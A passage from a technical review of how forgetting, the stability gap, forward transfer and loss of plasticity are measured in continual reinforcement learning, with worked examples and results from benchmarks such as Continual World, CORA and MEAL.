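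The two CORA formulas can give very different results. Suppose an agent goes through six games once and completely forgets each game as soon as it starts the next. The 2021 formula gives 10 for every pair of an earlier and a later game. The published formula gives 10 for only five of the fifteen pairs, an average of 3.3. On Atari, the reported forgetting of IMPALA, a standard algorithm with no protection against forgetting, fell from 5.6 in the first version to 2.3 in the published one. On Procgen, EWC forgot more than IMPALA in the first version (2.5 against 2.2) but less in the published one (0.7 against 1.2). The formula may not explain all of these differences, because the published version also counts only the first pass through the games and uses 20 seeds for Procgen instead of 5.

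In MEAL, Tomilin and colleagues use every test after a task ends, and not just the last one. For each test they compute

drop = max(0, (end-of-task score − current score) / end-of-task score),

and then take a weighted average of the drops, with

weight = exp(−λ × the fraction of the remaining training that has passed since the task ended).

A drop in performance just after the task ends therefore counts e^λ times as much as the same drop at the end of the run. In the example, task 1 scores 0.41 because performance collapsed straight away. If performance had stayed at 0.70 and collapsed to 0.20 only at the end, the score would have been 0.27. By this measure, an agent that finishes without the skill can look better than one that lost it briefly and got it back. The final drop is also needed to judge what the agent can do at the end of training.

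The time-weighting can also make severe forgetting look milder. In MEAL's easy kitchens, fine-tuning finished with an average score of 0.05 over 20 tasks, which an agent could get by scoring 1 in one kitchen and 0 in the other 19. Its forgetting score was only 0.70, probably because that score averages over time and includes the period before the agent had completely lost the skills.

### When low forgetting means little learning

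An agent that learns little has little to forget, as COOM's harder sequence showed. If its success on a task is only 0.3 when training on that task ends, forgetting on that task can be at most 0.3.

For example, agents in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* learned five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, and then went through all five again. Here are the results for four of the ten methods, averaged over 20 runs.

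| Method | Share of tasks learned | Mean success rate | Backward transfer | Normalised backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2Init | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.14 | −0.48 |
| EWC | 0.81 | 0.42 | −0.29 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.81 | −0.49 | −0.78 |
| TeLAPA | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.67 | −0.81 |

L2Init, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values, had the best backward transfer of the four methods but learned only 11% of the tasks. TeLAPA, the method the paper proposes, keeps a varied collection of policies for each task and tries some of them when a new task begins. It had the highest success rate and the worst backward transfer. The normalised score, which is meant to correct for how much an agent could lose, puts EWC ahead of L2Init, although their confidence intervals overlap. TeLAPA still looks forgetful on this score, so the other methods' low initial learning explains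 only part of the gap in backward transfer.

Relative forgetting corrects for this by dividing the loss by what the agent had learned. Suppose one agent falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on a task and another falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Absolute forgetting is 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other, although each agent lost a third of what it had. Relative forgetting,

1 − (final score / best earlier score),

is 0.33 for both. Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, proposed it for image classification. They give an example of two learners, one of which is exactly half as accurate as the other on every task at every stage. After five tasks, the usual measure of forgetting is 12.5 percentage points for the stronger learner and 6.25 for the weaker one, so the weaker learner looks better. Relative forgetting is 42% for both.

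Relative forgetting has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show that one agent in the first example still succeeds 60% of the time and the other only 20%. Papers that report it should also report end-of-task performance.

Relative forgetting also becomes unreliable when the earlier score is very low. If an agent succeeds in one of ten attempts after training and in none later, its relative forgetting is 1, meaning complete loss, although the two scores differ by only one success. Powers and colleagues warn that their forgetting scores are "less meaningful with low returns". Their scores for the household robot tasks in CHORES include −0.6 ± 0.6, −1.7 ± 1.7 and 2.0 ± 2.0, where the second number is the standard error over three runs. The standard error equals the size of the mean when two of the three runs score exactly zero, so each of these results may come from a single run. One safeguard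 is to include a task only if its end-of-task score passes a fixed threshold, such as half the reference run's score, and to report how many tasks passed for each method.

Relative forgetting also assumes that a score of zero means no skill. If random play earns 20 points and a trained agent earns 100, a fall from 100 to 20 is a complete loss, but relative forgetting is only 0.8. Relative forgetting can also have the wrong sign when returns are negative. A fall from −100 to −200 gives 1 − 2 = −1, which looks like an improvement. CORA avoids the sign problem by dividing by the absolute value of the best return. *ARROW* (2026) rescales every score so that 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of an agent trained on that task alone. It then subtracts as Continual World does, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 still counts three times as much as one from 0.3 to 0.2. Computing relative forgetting from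 these rescaled scores deals with both the zero-score problem and the sign problem.

A forgetting score of zero means little without a description of how the method achieved it, because some methods have zero forgetting by design. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the methods store the parameters learned for each task, so the forgetting table leaves them out and lists only two methods. This storage also rules out backward transfer, because later learning can't change the stored policy. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) saw this with PackNet in *Don't Forget the Critic*. PackNet did badly on the first task throughout the first pass through the sequence because it could use only the weights it had trained on that task. Meinert and colleagues note that an agent can also look stable if it stops updating its network or replays all its past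 experience.

### The stability gap

In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) named the stability gap, a temporary collapse in performance on earlier tasks that end-of-task tests can miss. They tested image classifiers after every gradient step and found that accuracy on earlier tasks dropped and only partly recovered, even with experience replay, which mixes a small stored set of old images into the training batches.

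They proposed two scores to capture it. The average minimum accuracy takes the lowest score on each earlier task since that task's own training ended and averages these over the earlier tasks. The worst-case accuracy after k tasks adds in the current task:

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × current task's score + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum accuracy.

In the four-task example, the lowest later scores on tasks 1 to 3 are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, which average 0.50. The worst-case score is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.60, compared with an average performance of 0.73. At the end of a task, the worst-case score can't exceed average performance, because an earlier task's minimum can't exceed its current score.

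The difference in De Lange and colleagues' experiments was much larger. In one experiment, a network with experience replay learned 100 classes of image in 20 tasks. Its final average accuracy was 32.9%, but its worst-case accuracy was 4.1%, and its average minimum accuracy on earlier tasks was 0.5%. At some point after learning almost any task, the network could barely do it. When De Lange and colleagues tested only every 1,000 steps, the average minimum accuracy was 3.6%, so infrequent testing made the network look more stable than it was.

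A third score, windowed forgetting, is the largest drop within any fixed number of consecutive tests. It doesn't require task boundaries. In the same experiment, the largest drop within ten tests, one per gradient step, averaged 56.6 percentage points. De Lange and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each task and found that the gap grew as the tasks became less alike.

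These temporary drops do no harm if people deploy the agent only after training. But if a robot keeps working while it learns, its worst performance may matter more than its average.

Minimum scores can be misleading in reinforcement learning because tests are noisy. Suppose an agent's true success rate on an old task stays at 0.5, and the experimenter tests it 50 times with ten attempts each, as Continual World does during each task. The lowest of the 50 results will average about 0.16, although the agent has not changed. The highest will average about 0.84. To measure this effect, the experimenter can save a copy of the agent, test it the same number of times without further training, and compare its minimum score with that of the agent that kept training.

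Poole and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained agents on five versions of a MiniHack navigation room, four times over, with 300,000 steps per task and a test every 60,000 steps. For each task, they measured how much training on it changed the scores on all five tasks. Final transfer is the difference between the scores before and after that training, and worst transfer is the difference between the score before it and the lowest score during it. Both differences are divided by the best return and multiplied by ten.

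When DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm, trained on the first room, its final transfer was −0.08 ± 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero, but its worst transfer was −0.50 ± 0.07. A drop of 0.50 is 5% of the best return, but this is an average over all the tasks and passes, so some individual drops may have been larger. The tests were also too infrequent to catch short drops.

Final transfer can also make an unstable agent look good. DQN had the highest final transfer of the nine methods when it trained on the fourth room, probably because it was regaining skills it had lost earlier. Its average returns on the five tasks were between 0.45 and 0.70, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the best method.

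The experiment also showed a kind of loss that the usual forgetting formulas don't cover. In the second pass, DQN's score on the first room fell while the agent was training on that same room. Poole and colleagues think the score fell because the replay buffer was still full of experience from the fifth room.

*The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* tested for the gap directly, using its benchmark of rotated or mirrored observations. Three tasks were based on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart with discrete actions) and three on InvertedPendulum (a similar balancing task with continuous actions). DQN and SAC-D learned the CartPole tasks, and DDPG and SAC the InvertedPendulum tasks.

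When a new task began, each agent kept training on all the earlier ones, so missing data can't explain any drop in performance. Each task had its own replay buffer and supplied an equal share of every training batch. At each switch, the researchers emptied the buffers, reset the optimiser and collected 1,000 new steps from every task so far before updating the network again.

For the first 30,000 steps of each task, they tested the agent on all tasks every 15 steps, running 15 episodes per task. That is one test episode per task for every training step, which is feasible only because the environments are so simple. They chose each algorithm's learning rate using 10 seeds, then ran the experiment with 50 new ones.

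For all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. The drops remained when the researchers kept the optimiser's state and the replay buffers across switches, when they reset the exploration settings, and when they used the interquartile mean, which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the runs.

They also saved each run's network weights after every task and measured task 1 performance at points along the straight lines between them. For SAC and SAC-D, performance stayed close to that of the saved networks along the whole line, even though it had dropped sharply during training. So it was possible to get from the old network to the new one without losing task 1, but training took a different path. For DQN and DDPG, performance also dropped along the straight lines.

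The result is solid for these tasks, and it shows that a method can fail temporarily even with a good training objective that includes all the old tasks. But the tasks are small and differ only in how the agent sees the state, so the experiment doesn't show how deep or how long the drops would be on a sequence like Continual World.

Work on image classification suggests that the optimiser partly causes the stability gap. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the clearest gaps with Adam and momentum, which carry information from past gradients into each new step and overshoot when the task changes. Gradient information left over from the old task can't be the whole explanation in reinforcement learning, since the gap occurred whether or not Adam was reset. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026)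 reduced the temporary drop in performance in an image-classification test by smoothing the loss.

### Skills that are hidden, not lost

An agent that scores badly on an old task may still have the skill but fail to use it at the right time, or it may need a little more training to recover the skill.

In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler and others use the term interference for the problem mentioned earlier, in which tasks reward different goals from the same observation. Suppose two tasks show the agent the same corridor, with the reward on the left in one and on the right in the other. If the agent goes left with probability *q*, it succeeds with probability *q* on the first task and 1 − *q* on the second, so its average score is 0.5 for any *q*. An agent that learned each task perfectly in turn would drop from 1 to 0 on the first, which every forgetting formula would count as complete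 forgetting. Better memory can't help, because no single policy can do both tasks without knowing which one it faces. Kessler and others found that existing methods with a single network and a shared replay buffer fail here, so their own method uses separate heads.

To distinguish interference from forgetting, an experimenter can test the agent twice on each old task, once letting it choose which head to use and once giving it the correct head. Suppose the end-of-task score was 0.90, and at the end of the sequence the agent scores 0.40 when it chooses the head and 0.85 with the correct one. Then 0.05 of the drop is lost skill and 0.45 comes from choosing the wrong head. If the network has only one head, the experimenter can try the same test with a task identifier as an extra input, but only if the agent trained with the identifier.

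A skill may also come back after a few tries. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, propose training a network on a few examples of a task before testing it. They saved the network after every task in a sequence and tested each saved version on every task, with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 training examples. Testing a sequence of 20 tasks this way requires 2,000 rounds.

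With no examples, a network trained without any protection against forgetting often scored close to chance on old tasks, which looks like catastrophic forgetting. After five examples, it recovered much of its earlier accuracy and approached the accuracy of methods that replay old data during training. The network might simply have been good at learning from a few examples, so Inamdar and colleagues also tested it on tasks it had not yet trained on. Accuracy rose much less on those tasks, which suggests that the network had kept something from the old ones.

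All of their tests were in image classification. The idea is harder to apply in reinforcement learning because a few episodes give some agents more information than others. An agent that still moves roughly the right way may find the reward in its first few episodes and recover quickly, while one whose behavior has changed more may never reach it, even if much of the old skill is still in its network. The result would therefore depend on exploration as well as on what the agent has kept.

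*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* similarly measures how long a reinforcement learning agent takes to reach a set success rate. In the experiment above, fine-tuning took about half as long as training from scratch, and TeLAPA took about an eighth as long, although the times varied widely between runs. This suggests that fine-tuned agents keep something useful even when their scores on old tasks have fallen far. But the MiniGrid tasks share skills such as navigating and picking up objects, so some of the speed may come from general ability rather than memory of a particular task. To separate the two, an experimenter could also measure how quickly the agent learns a similar task it has never seen.

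## How to measure the ability to learn new tasks

A forgetting score compares an agent's performance with its earlier performance. Measuring plasticity requires comparing the agent with a reference run that did not include the earlier training.

### Forward transfer

Forward transfer measures how much faster or slower an agent learns a task after training on earlier tasks than it does in the reference run. The usual formula compares the two runs by the area under the learning curve (AUC), which is the average score over the task's training period.

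| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced agent | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fresh agent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues define

forward transfer = (AUC − reference AUC) / (1 − reference AUC).

The experienced agent is 0.1 below the fresh agent, and the largest possible improvement over the fresh agent is 0.5, so forward transfer is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2. A value of 1 would require a perfect score from the first step.

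Now suppose the task is easier, so that the fresh agent has an AUC of 0.9 and the experienced one 0.8. The gap is still 0.1, but forward transfer is −0.1/0.1 = −1.0, five times as bad. Dividing by the room for improvement makes sense for gains, since an agent can't gain much on a task that a fresh agent learns almost at once. It makes less sense for losses, because the agent can still lose the whole 0.9. Forward transfer can't rise above 1, but an agent that never succeeds gets −(reference AUC)/(1 − reference AUC), which falls without limit as the reference AUC approaches 1.

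| Reference AUC | Forward transfer of an agent that never succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | −3.00 |
| 0.90 | −9.00 |

This affects results in Continual World, where the agent that kept all its past experience scored −2.92 on a pushing task and −0.24 on placing an object on a shelf. It got exactly the same scores when the tasks were repeated, so it probably never succeeded at either. If so, the reference AUCs were about 0.74 and 0.19, and complete failure was penalized about twelve times as much on pushing, the easier task.

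Easy tasks can even change the sign of the average forward transfer. If the reference AUC on a hard task is 0.2 and the agent reaches 0.6, its forward transfer is 0.5. If the reference AUC on an easy task is 0.9 and the agent reaches 0.8, its forward transfer is −1.0. The mean is −0.25, although the agent's average AUC is 0.15 higher than the fresh agent's. Reporting the plain difference in AUC next to forward transfer would reveal this discrepancy. Wołczyk and colleagues avoid tasks with a reference AUC of 1, where the formula divides by zero, but they would still allow a task with a reference AUC of 0.95, which could dominate the average.

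Papers also differ on whether to include the first task in the average. Wołczyk and colleagues include it, while Pan and colleagues start from the second task, since nothing can transfer to the first. Forward transfer on the first task is still worth computing as a check, because it should be about zero. In Continual World it was 0.13 for fine-tuning, −0.49 for PackNet and 0.43 for the agent that kept all its experience. PackNet limits the size of its gradients very tightly, and the agent that kept all its experience trains on batches four times the usual size, so both probably learn at a different speed from the reference agent regardless of earlier learning. Leaving out the first task raises PackNet's average from 0.18 to 0.21 in the per-task results, which puts it level with fine-tuning instead of slightly behind.

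If the reference agent is badly tuned, every other agent will appear to benefit from experience. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the settings shared by all their methods by running fine-tuning on the full sequence of tasks, so those settings may suit a fine-tuned agent slightly better than one that learns a single task.

### End-of-task scores and intransigence

End-of-task performance can be measured without calculating an area, and readers can often work out its average from a published table. For example, the average end-of-task score in Continual World is the final average performance plus forgetting.

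| Method (CW20) | Final average | Forgetting | End-of-task average | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| L2 (equal penalty on moving any weight) | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Keeping all experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning learned the tasks about as well as PackNet, but its performance was close to zero by the end of training. L2 forgot almost nothing, but it learned little more than half as much as either of the other methods.

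The measures in the last two columns agree fairly well in this table, but they can contradict each other. To see how, we can compare three hypothetical experienced agents with a fresh agent whose score climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 over the training period, which gives a reference AUC of 0.45.

| Experienced agent | End-of-task score | AUC | Forward transfer | Shortfall at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
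| Reaches 0.9 after a tenth of the steps | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.74 | 0.0 |
| Reaches 0.6 after a tenth of the steps and stays there | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.3 |
| Learns nothing for half the steps, then climbs to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.225 | −0.41 | 0.0 |

The second agent has positive forward transfer even though it ends up clearly worse than a fresh one. This could happen if the network has lost some plasticity but still has useful skills from earlier tasks, so it starts quickly but can't improve much. Reporting only forward transfer would miss the second agent's worse final performance, and reporting only end-of-task scores would miss the third agent's slow start.

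The shortfall in the last column is a version of intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues define for image classification as

intransigence on task k = accuracy of a reference network on task k − p(k,k).

Lower values are better, and a negative value means that learning in sequence helped. Their reference network trains on the data from all tasks up to and including k, whereas the reference run for forward transfer trains on task k alone. They wanted to measure the inability to learn, and a network with access to all the data shows what the learner could have achieved. They also allow a reference that needs less computation when this one needs too much.

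Measuring intransigence against an agent trained on all tasks at once does not carry over well to reinforcement learning. PackNet outscored such an agent on Continual World, so its intransigence would be negative. This would suggest that learning one task at a time helped, but joint training may simply have gone badly. A paper that reports intransigence should therefore state what its reference agent was trained on and how well that agent did.

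Intransigence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how well gradient steps work. A classifier with one output layer for all classes has to tell new classes apart from old ones that it may no longer see. Chaudhry and colleagues found that storing a few examples from earlier tasks reduced intransigence significantly, because the examples help the network make this distinction.

### Zero-shot transfer

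Powers and colleagues call intransigence possibly the most accurate way to measure forward transfer, but CORA uses the cheaper comparison with an untrained agent mentioned earlier:

zero-shot transfer from task j to task i = 10 × (score on task i after training on task j − untrained agent's score on task i) / best score on task i.

Suppose an agent scores 0.05 on a task before any training and 0.10 after training on an earlier task. If its best score on the task is 0.80, its zero-shot transfer is 10 × (0.10 − 0.05)/0.80 ≈ 0.6.

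In CORA's first version, the standard algorithm IMPALA had an average zero-shot transfer of 0.2 on Atari and 4.3 on MiniHack. The Atari result is consistent with the games having almost nothing in common. The MiniHack result means that, on tasks the agent had not reached yet, its gain over an untrained agent averaged 43% of its best return. Some of this transfer came from the design of the MiniHack sequence, in which three pairs of training tasks share a test environment.

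Zero-shot transfer is measured before the agent trains on the new task, so an agent that froze its network after task 5 could still have a high score on task 6. On MiniHack, CLEAR, a method that replays old experience, had an average zero-shot transfer of 3.1, but Powers and colleagues saw that it struggled to learn the later tasks, which they describe as a failure to maintain plasticity.

The zero-shot transfer score also makes little sense for agents with a separate output head for each task. The head for a new task is untrained, so the agent acts more or less at random whatever the rest of the network has learned. Papers use "forward transfer" for both zero-shot transfer and the measure based on AUC, and Pan and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

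The gain during training, p(j,j) − p(j−1,j), also takes little compute to measure, but it has the opposite fault. An agent that starts a task at 0.7 thanks to earlier experience and finishes at 0.8 gains only 0.1. An agent that starts at 0 and finishes at 0.6 gains 0.6, so it looks more plastic even though it ends up less capable.

### What forward transfer mixes together

Forward transfer depends on how much the agent can reuse from earlier tasks, whether its network can still learn, and the data it collects when the task begins. For methods that protect old weights, it also depends on how strong the protection is. These effects can cancel out. An agent that reuses a lot of old knowledge but has lost a lot of plasticity might learn a task as fast as a newly initialized agent, giving a forward transfer of zero.

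Wołczyk and colleagues measured reuse by training agents on every pair of their ten tasks, one after the other. Most transfers were positive, but the amount depended much more on the second task than on the first. Average transfer for each second task ranged from −0.05 (pushing) to 0.59 (pushing an object back), with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.07 for the first-task averages. If agents were mainly reusing specific skills, the first task should matter more. Some tasks may benefit from any network that has already learned something about moving the arm.

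Forgetting can also limit forward transfer, because an agent can't reuse what it has lost, but better retention doesn't guarantee better transfer, even when the agent needs an old skill. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helps with C more than B does. An agent that trained on A and then C had a forward transfer of 0.57 on C. When it trained on B in between, transfer was 0.40 with fine-tuning, 0.19 with PackNet and 0.08 with EWC. Fine-tuning forgets the most of the three but had the highest transfer, probably because it leaves the weights free to change.

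The strongest evidence about data collection comes from the experiment described earlier, in which agents trained on the same task twice in a row. They transferred much more when they kept their replay buffer or skipped the random actions at the start. On the pushing task, for example, transfer was −0.01 without the old buffer and 0.64 with it. From the first number alone, it would be easy to blame the network. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that SAC, the learning algorithm, learns poorly when its data suddenly changes to a small set of random actions.

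Better exploration can also raise forward transfer directly. Meinert and colleagues describe later work by Wołczyk and others in which agents explored new tasks using their earlier policies, which improved transfer beyond what the agents gained from imitating their own past behavior.

### Learning the same ten tasks again

Fine-tuning, PackNet and EWC all had lower forward transfer on CW20's second pass through its ten tasks than on the first, although an agent that remembers what it learned should do better the second time. Fine-tuning's fell from 0.32 to 0.08 and PackNet's from 0.21 to 0.17, while EWC's per-task scores average about 0.02 for the first pass and −0.39 for the second. With 20 runs per method, the fall for fine-tuning is far larger than the noise, and it occurred on nine of the ten tasks.

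Dividing by the room for improvement exaggerates the fall somewhat. Pushing has a high reference AUC, which leaves little room for improvement, and fine-tuning's transfer on it dropped from −0.11 to −0.79. This accounts for 0.07 of the overall fall of 0.24. Transfer on the other nine tasks still fell by an average of 0.18.

Wołczyk and colleagues also calculated the level of transfer that they think a good method should reach, which they call the reference transfer. For each task, they take the largest transfer from any earlier task in their experiments with pairs, and they average these over the sequence:

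reference transfer = (1/N) × sum over tasks i from 2 to N of the largest transfer to task i from any earlier task.

For CW20 this is 0.46. The same calculation for the second pass alone, when the agent has already trained on all ten tasks, gives about 0.50, but fine-tuning actually scored 0.08.

A method could beat the reference transfer by combining skills from several earlier tasks. The reference may also be slightly too high, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate the true value. If all ten earlier tasks helped equally and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, the largest would be about 0.09 too high on average, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.4.

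Emptying the replay buffer and acting at random at the start of each task explains part of the gap, but both happen at every switch, so they can't by themselves explain why the second pass was worse than the first. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have lost plasticity or that something in the set-up may have hindered exploration, but didn't test either explanation. For EWC, the growing penalty on weight changes is another possible explanation.

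Fine-tuning's average transfer of 0.08 also combines very different results across tasks. On the second pass, its transfer was 0.73 for unplugging a peg and −0.79 for pushing. The same average could result if the network learned most tasks about as fast as a fresh network, or if it learned some faster because it remembered them and others much more slowly.

### Returning to the same games

Experiments to detect loss of plasticity try to keep the task fixed and vary only how much the agent has trained beforehand. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao et al., 2023) did this by training Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on five Atari games repeatedly in the same order, with 20 million frames per visit. The agent kept its weights and replay buffer at each switch, but the buffer held only 1 million frames, so it no longer contained any old experience of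 a game when the agent returned to it.

On the first visit, Rainbow learned the games reasonably well. On later visits, it learned most of them more slowly and usually reached a lower final score, and eventually it stopped improving. The pattern was similar with ten games, with 50 million frames per visit, and with DQN instead of Rainbow. It was similar but weaker with 10 million frames per visit.

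Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with an idealised "reset agent" that starts from scratch on every visit to a game. They estimated this agent's performance by recording how a freshly initialised Rainbow learned each game on its first visit and copying that curve for every later visit. This is a sensible way to save computation, since a reset agent should perform the same each time on average, but it leaves out the variation between repeated resets. They used only five runs per condition because some runs lasted 50 days. They say their results show that such failures can happen, but don't prove that they always will.

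Their second experiment supports that caution. It switched the agent between modes of a single game, which change the rules or the controls. Rainbow clearly lost plasticity in Breakout. In Freeway it recovered faster on later visits and beat its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in every mode except one. The loss therefore depends on which tasks the agent trains on, and Abbas and colleagues note that the relevant similarity between tasks is hard to judge beforehand.

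An agent that does as well on a later visit to a game as it did before may still have lost plasticity, because remembering some of the game could make up for the loss. It helps to add another reference run, as Abbas and colleagues did by also training an agent on each game for 200 million frames without interruption. They compared both references with a version of Rainbow that uses a different activation function, CReLU, which passes on both the positive and the negative part of each unit's input so that units rarely become inactive.

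The CReLU agent matched or beat the reset agent on later visits, so it had kept its ability to learn. But it had to relearn each game each time it returned, and in three of the five games it fell further and further behind the uninterrupted agent. Comparing an agent with both references distinguishes the two failures. Falling below the reset agent indicates a loss of plasticity, and keeping up with the reset agent but falling below the uninterrupted agent indicates forgetting.

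### Comparing an experienced network with a fresh one

A fresh network can also serve as the reference when tasks never repeat. Dohare and colleagues did this in an experiment with a growing number of image classes, where the experienced network at first performed better than networks retrained from scratch but eventually performed worse.

This comparison also measures the net effect of feature reuse and plasticity loss. The experienced network led at first because it had already learned useful image features, which hid any early loss of plasticity. Tasks with little to reuse, such as the scrambled-pixel images described earlier, make the comparison a purer test of trainability. However, the results are then less informative about ordinary sequences, where useful old features might make up for much of the loss.

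Changing the output layer can also make plasticity harder to measure. Meinert and colleagues point out that the image experiments either reset the classification layer or added new output units at each task boundary. Part of the network was therefore new each time, and the agent was told when tasks changed. Keeping the same output layer throughout would test plasticity more strictly.

In reinforcement learning, the two networks also collect different data, since an experienced agent may miss a reward that a fresh agent finds by moving at random. This matters most on tasks with rare rewards, and less on tasks like those in Continual World, where the reward guides the agent throughout.

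### One new task, introduced at different points

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, used a probe task to test whether CLEAR keeps its plasticity as its replay buffer grows. CLEAR trains on a mixture of new and replayed experience, usually half of each, and adds a penalty when the network's outputs on replayed experience drift from what they were when the agent collected it.

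In one experiment, agents cycled through three tasks in DMLab, a set of 3D environments. In separate runs, they also trained on a fourth task, with a map that varies at random, at different points in the sequence. The agents hadn't seen this task earlier in the run, so they couldn't have remembered it, and it was the same task in every run, so its difficulty couldn't have changed.

CLEAR and an agent with no replay each learned the probe task equally well wherever it appeared in the sequence. An agent that learned only from replayed experience did much worse on the probe when it came later, because the probe then made up less of the buffer. If the buffer keeps everything and all tasks are the same length, a probe that comes after three tasks makes up a quarter of the buffer by the time it ends, but a probe that comes after twelve makes up only 8%. With CLEAR's mixture of new and replayed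 experience, at least half of every batch comes from the current task.

The ordinary scores showed this weakness less consistently. Rolnick and colleagues report the average reward over the whole run for each of the three cycling tasks. The agent that learned only from replay nearly matched standard CLEAR on two of them (31.1 against 31.4, and 7.5 against 8.0) and fell clearly behind only on the third (13.4 against 18.1).

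The probe result is weaker evidence that CLEAR preserves plasticity over a long lifetime. An agent with no replay also learned the probe equally well at every point, so the run probably wasn't long enough, or the tasks weren't different enough, for an ordinary network to lose plasticity. The experiment therefore can't show that CLEAR prevents that loss. CLEAR also struggled with later tasks in CORA's longer MiniHack sequence, which is another reason to doubt that the probe result extends to longer runs. Meinert and colleagues call the result unusually direct evidence of stability and plasticity together, but note that it covers a small family of tasks and doesn't test whether the agent can revise old behavior that has become wrong.

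A probe also requires an extra run for each position in the task sequence, unless the experimenter saves copies of one agent at several points and trains each copy on the probe. With copies, the probe doesn't affect training on the main sequence.

### MEAL's two ratios

Tomilin and colleagues put a number on the decline over repeated tasks. They trained a fine-tuned agent on a sequence of ten easy kitchens, repeated the sequence up to ten times, and compared each later pass with the first. For each pass over a task, they smooth the reward and compute its running average, which at step *t* is the mean of all the rewards in that pass so far. They then define

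AUC-loss = 1 − (area under the running average in a later pass / area under it in the first pass)

final-performance ratio = running average at the end of a later pass / running average at the end of the first pass.

An AUC-loss of 0 and a final-performance ratio of 1 mean that the agent learned as well as it did the first time.

| Number of passes | AUC-loss | Final-performance ratio |
|---|---|---|
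| 3 | 0.166 ± 0.052 | 0.926 ± 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.201 ± 0.018 | 0.891 ± 0.066 |

With three passes, the interval for the final-performance ratio includes 1, so only the AUC-loss shows a clear decline. With ten passes, both measures show one. The figures average over all the later passes. If the first three passes of the longer experiment went like the shorter one, the AUC-loss averaged about 0.21 over passes four to ten, which would mean most of the decline came early. Four of the ten kitchens showed a clear decline and two showed almost none.

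The name "final-performance ratio" is misleading, because the running average at the end of a pass is the mean reward over the whole pass. Suppose an agent earns nothing for the first 50% of the first pass and then a reward of 1 at every step. In a later pass, it earns nothing until 60% of the way through, then 1 at every step. Its performance at the end is the same both times, but the final-performance ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The AUC-loss is 0.39, because the area under a running average gives extra weight to early rewards. AUC-loss is therefore sensitive to slower learning but is a poor measure of final performance. A ratio of the actual scores in the last tests of each pass would measure final performance directly.

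The first pass is also a flawed reference because the agent reached the tenth kitchen after training on nine others, so the baseline already includes any plasticity lost along the way. In MEAL's main experiment on easy kitchens, fine-tuning had a forward transfer of −0.32, which suggests that agents were already learning more slowly than fresh ones within a single sequence. This number should be interpreted cautiously because MEAL's scores can exceed 1, where the formula breaks down, but it is still a good reason to include a fresh agent as a baseline too.

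### Where the older findings stand

Recent work confirms that deep reinforcement-learning agents can lose plasticity, and has found this in more settings. Most early tests in reinforcement learning used off-policy algorithms such as DQN, which learn from stored experience. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) extended the tests to algorithms that learn only from the current policy's recent experience. The 2026 version of MEAL found the loss in teams of agents that cook together. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues) links the loss to the state of the network when a new task begins, which helps more with diagnosing the loss than with scoring it.

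The size of the loss is much less certain. MEAL's decline was far milder than the collapse on Atari, and this may be due not only to its separate output heads but also to fewer network updates. Tomilin and colleagues stress that their agents took over 10 billion environment steps, more than in earlier studies, but environment steps may be the wrong measure of how much a network has trained. MEAL takes 15,616 gradient steps per task, so ten passes over ten tasks come to about 1.6 million. At the usual Atari rate of one update for every 16 frames, Rainbow makes about 1.25 million in a single visit of 20 million frames. If loss of plasticity builds up with the number of updates, MEAL's agents were still at an early stage compared with those in the Atari experiment. The batches also differ greatly in size, so this comparison is rough, but a study of plasticity should report gradient steps as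 well as environment steps.

Evidence that an agent can both remember old tasks and keep learning new ones is scarcer. In their October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues conclude that none of the results they examined shows lasting stability and plasticity together. They want experimenters to test new learning at several stages of an agent's life, and to test whether the agent keeps old skills, can regain lost ones and can revise those that no longer work. They add that learning a late task successfully is weak evidence if the agent received new components for that task. This caveat applies to every benchmark that adds an output head at each task switch.

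## Finding out why an agent has stopped learning

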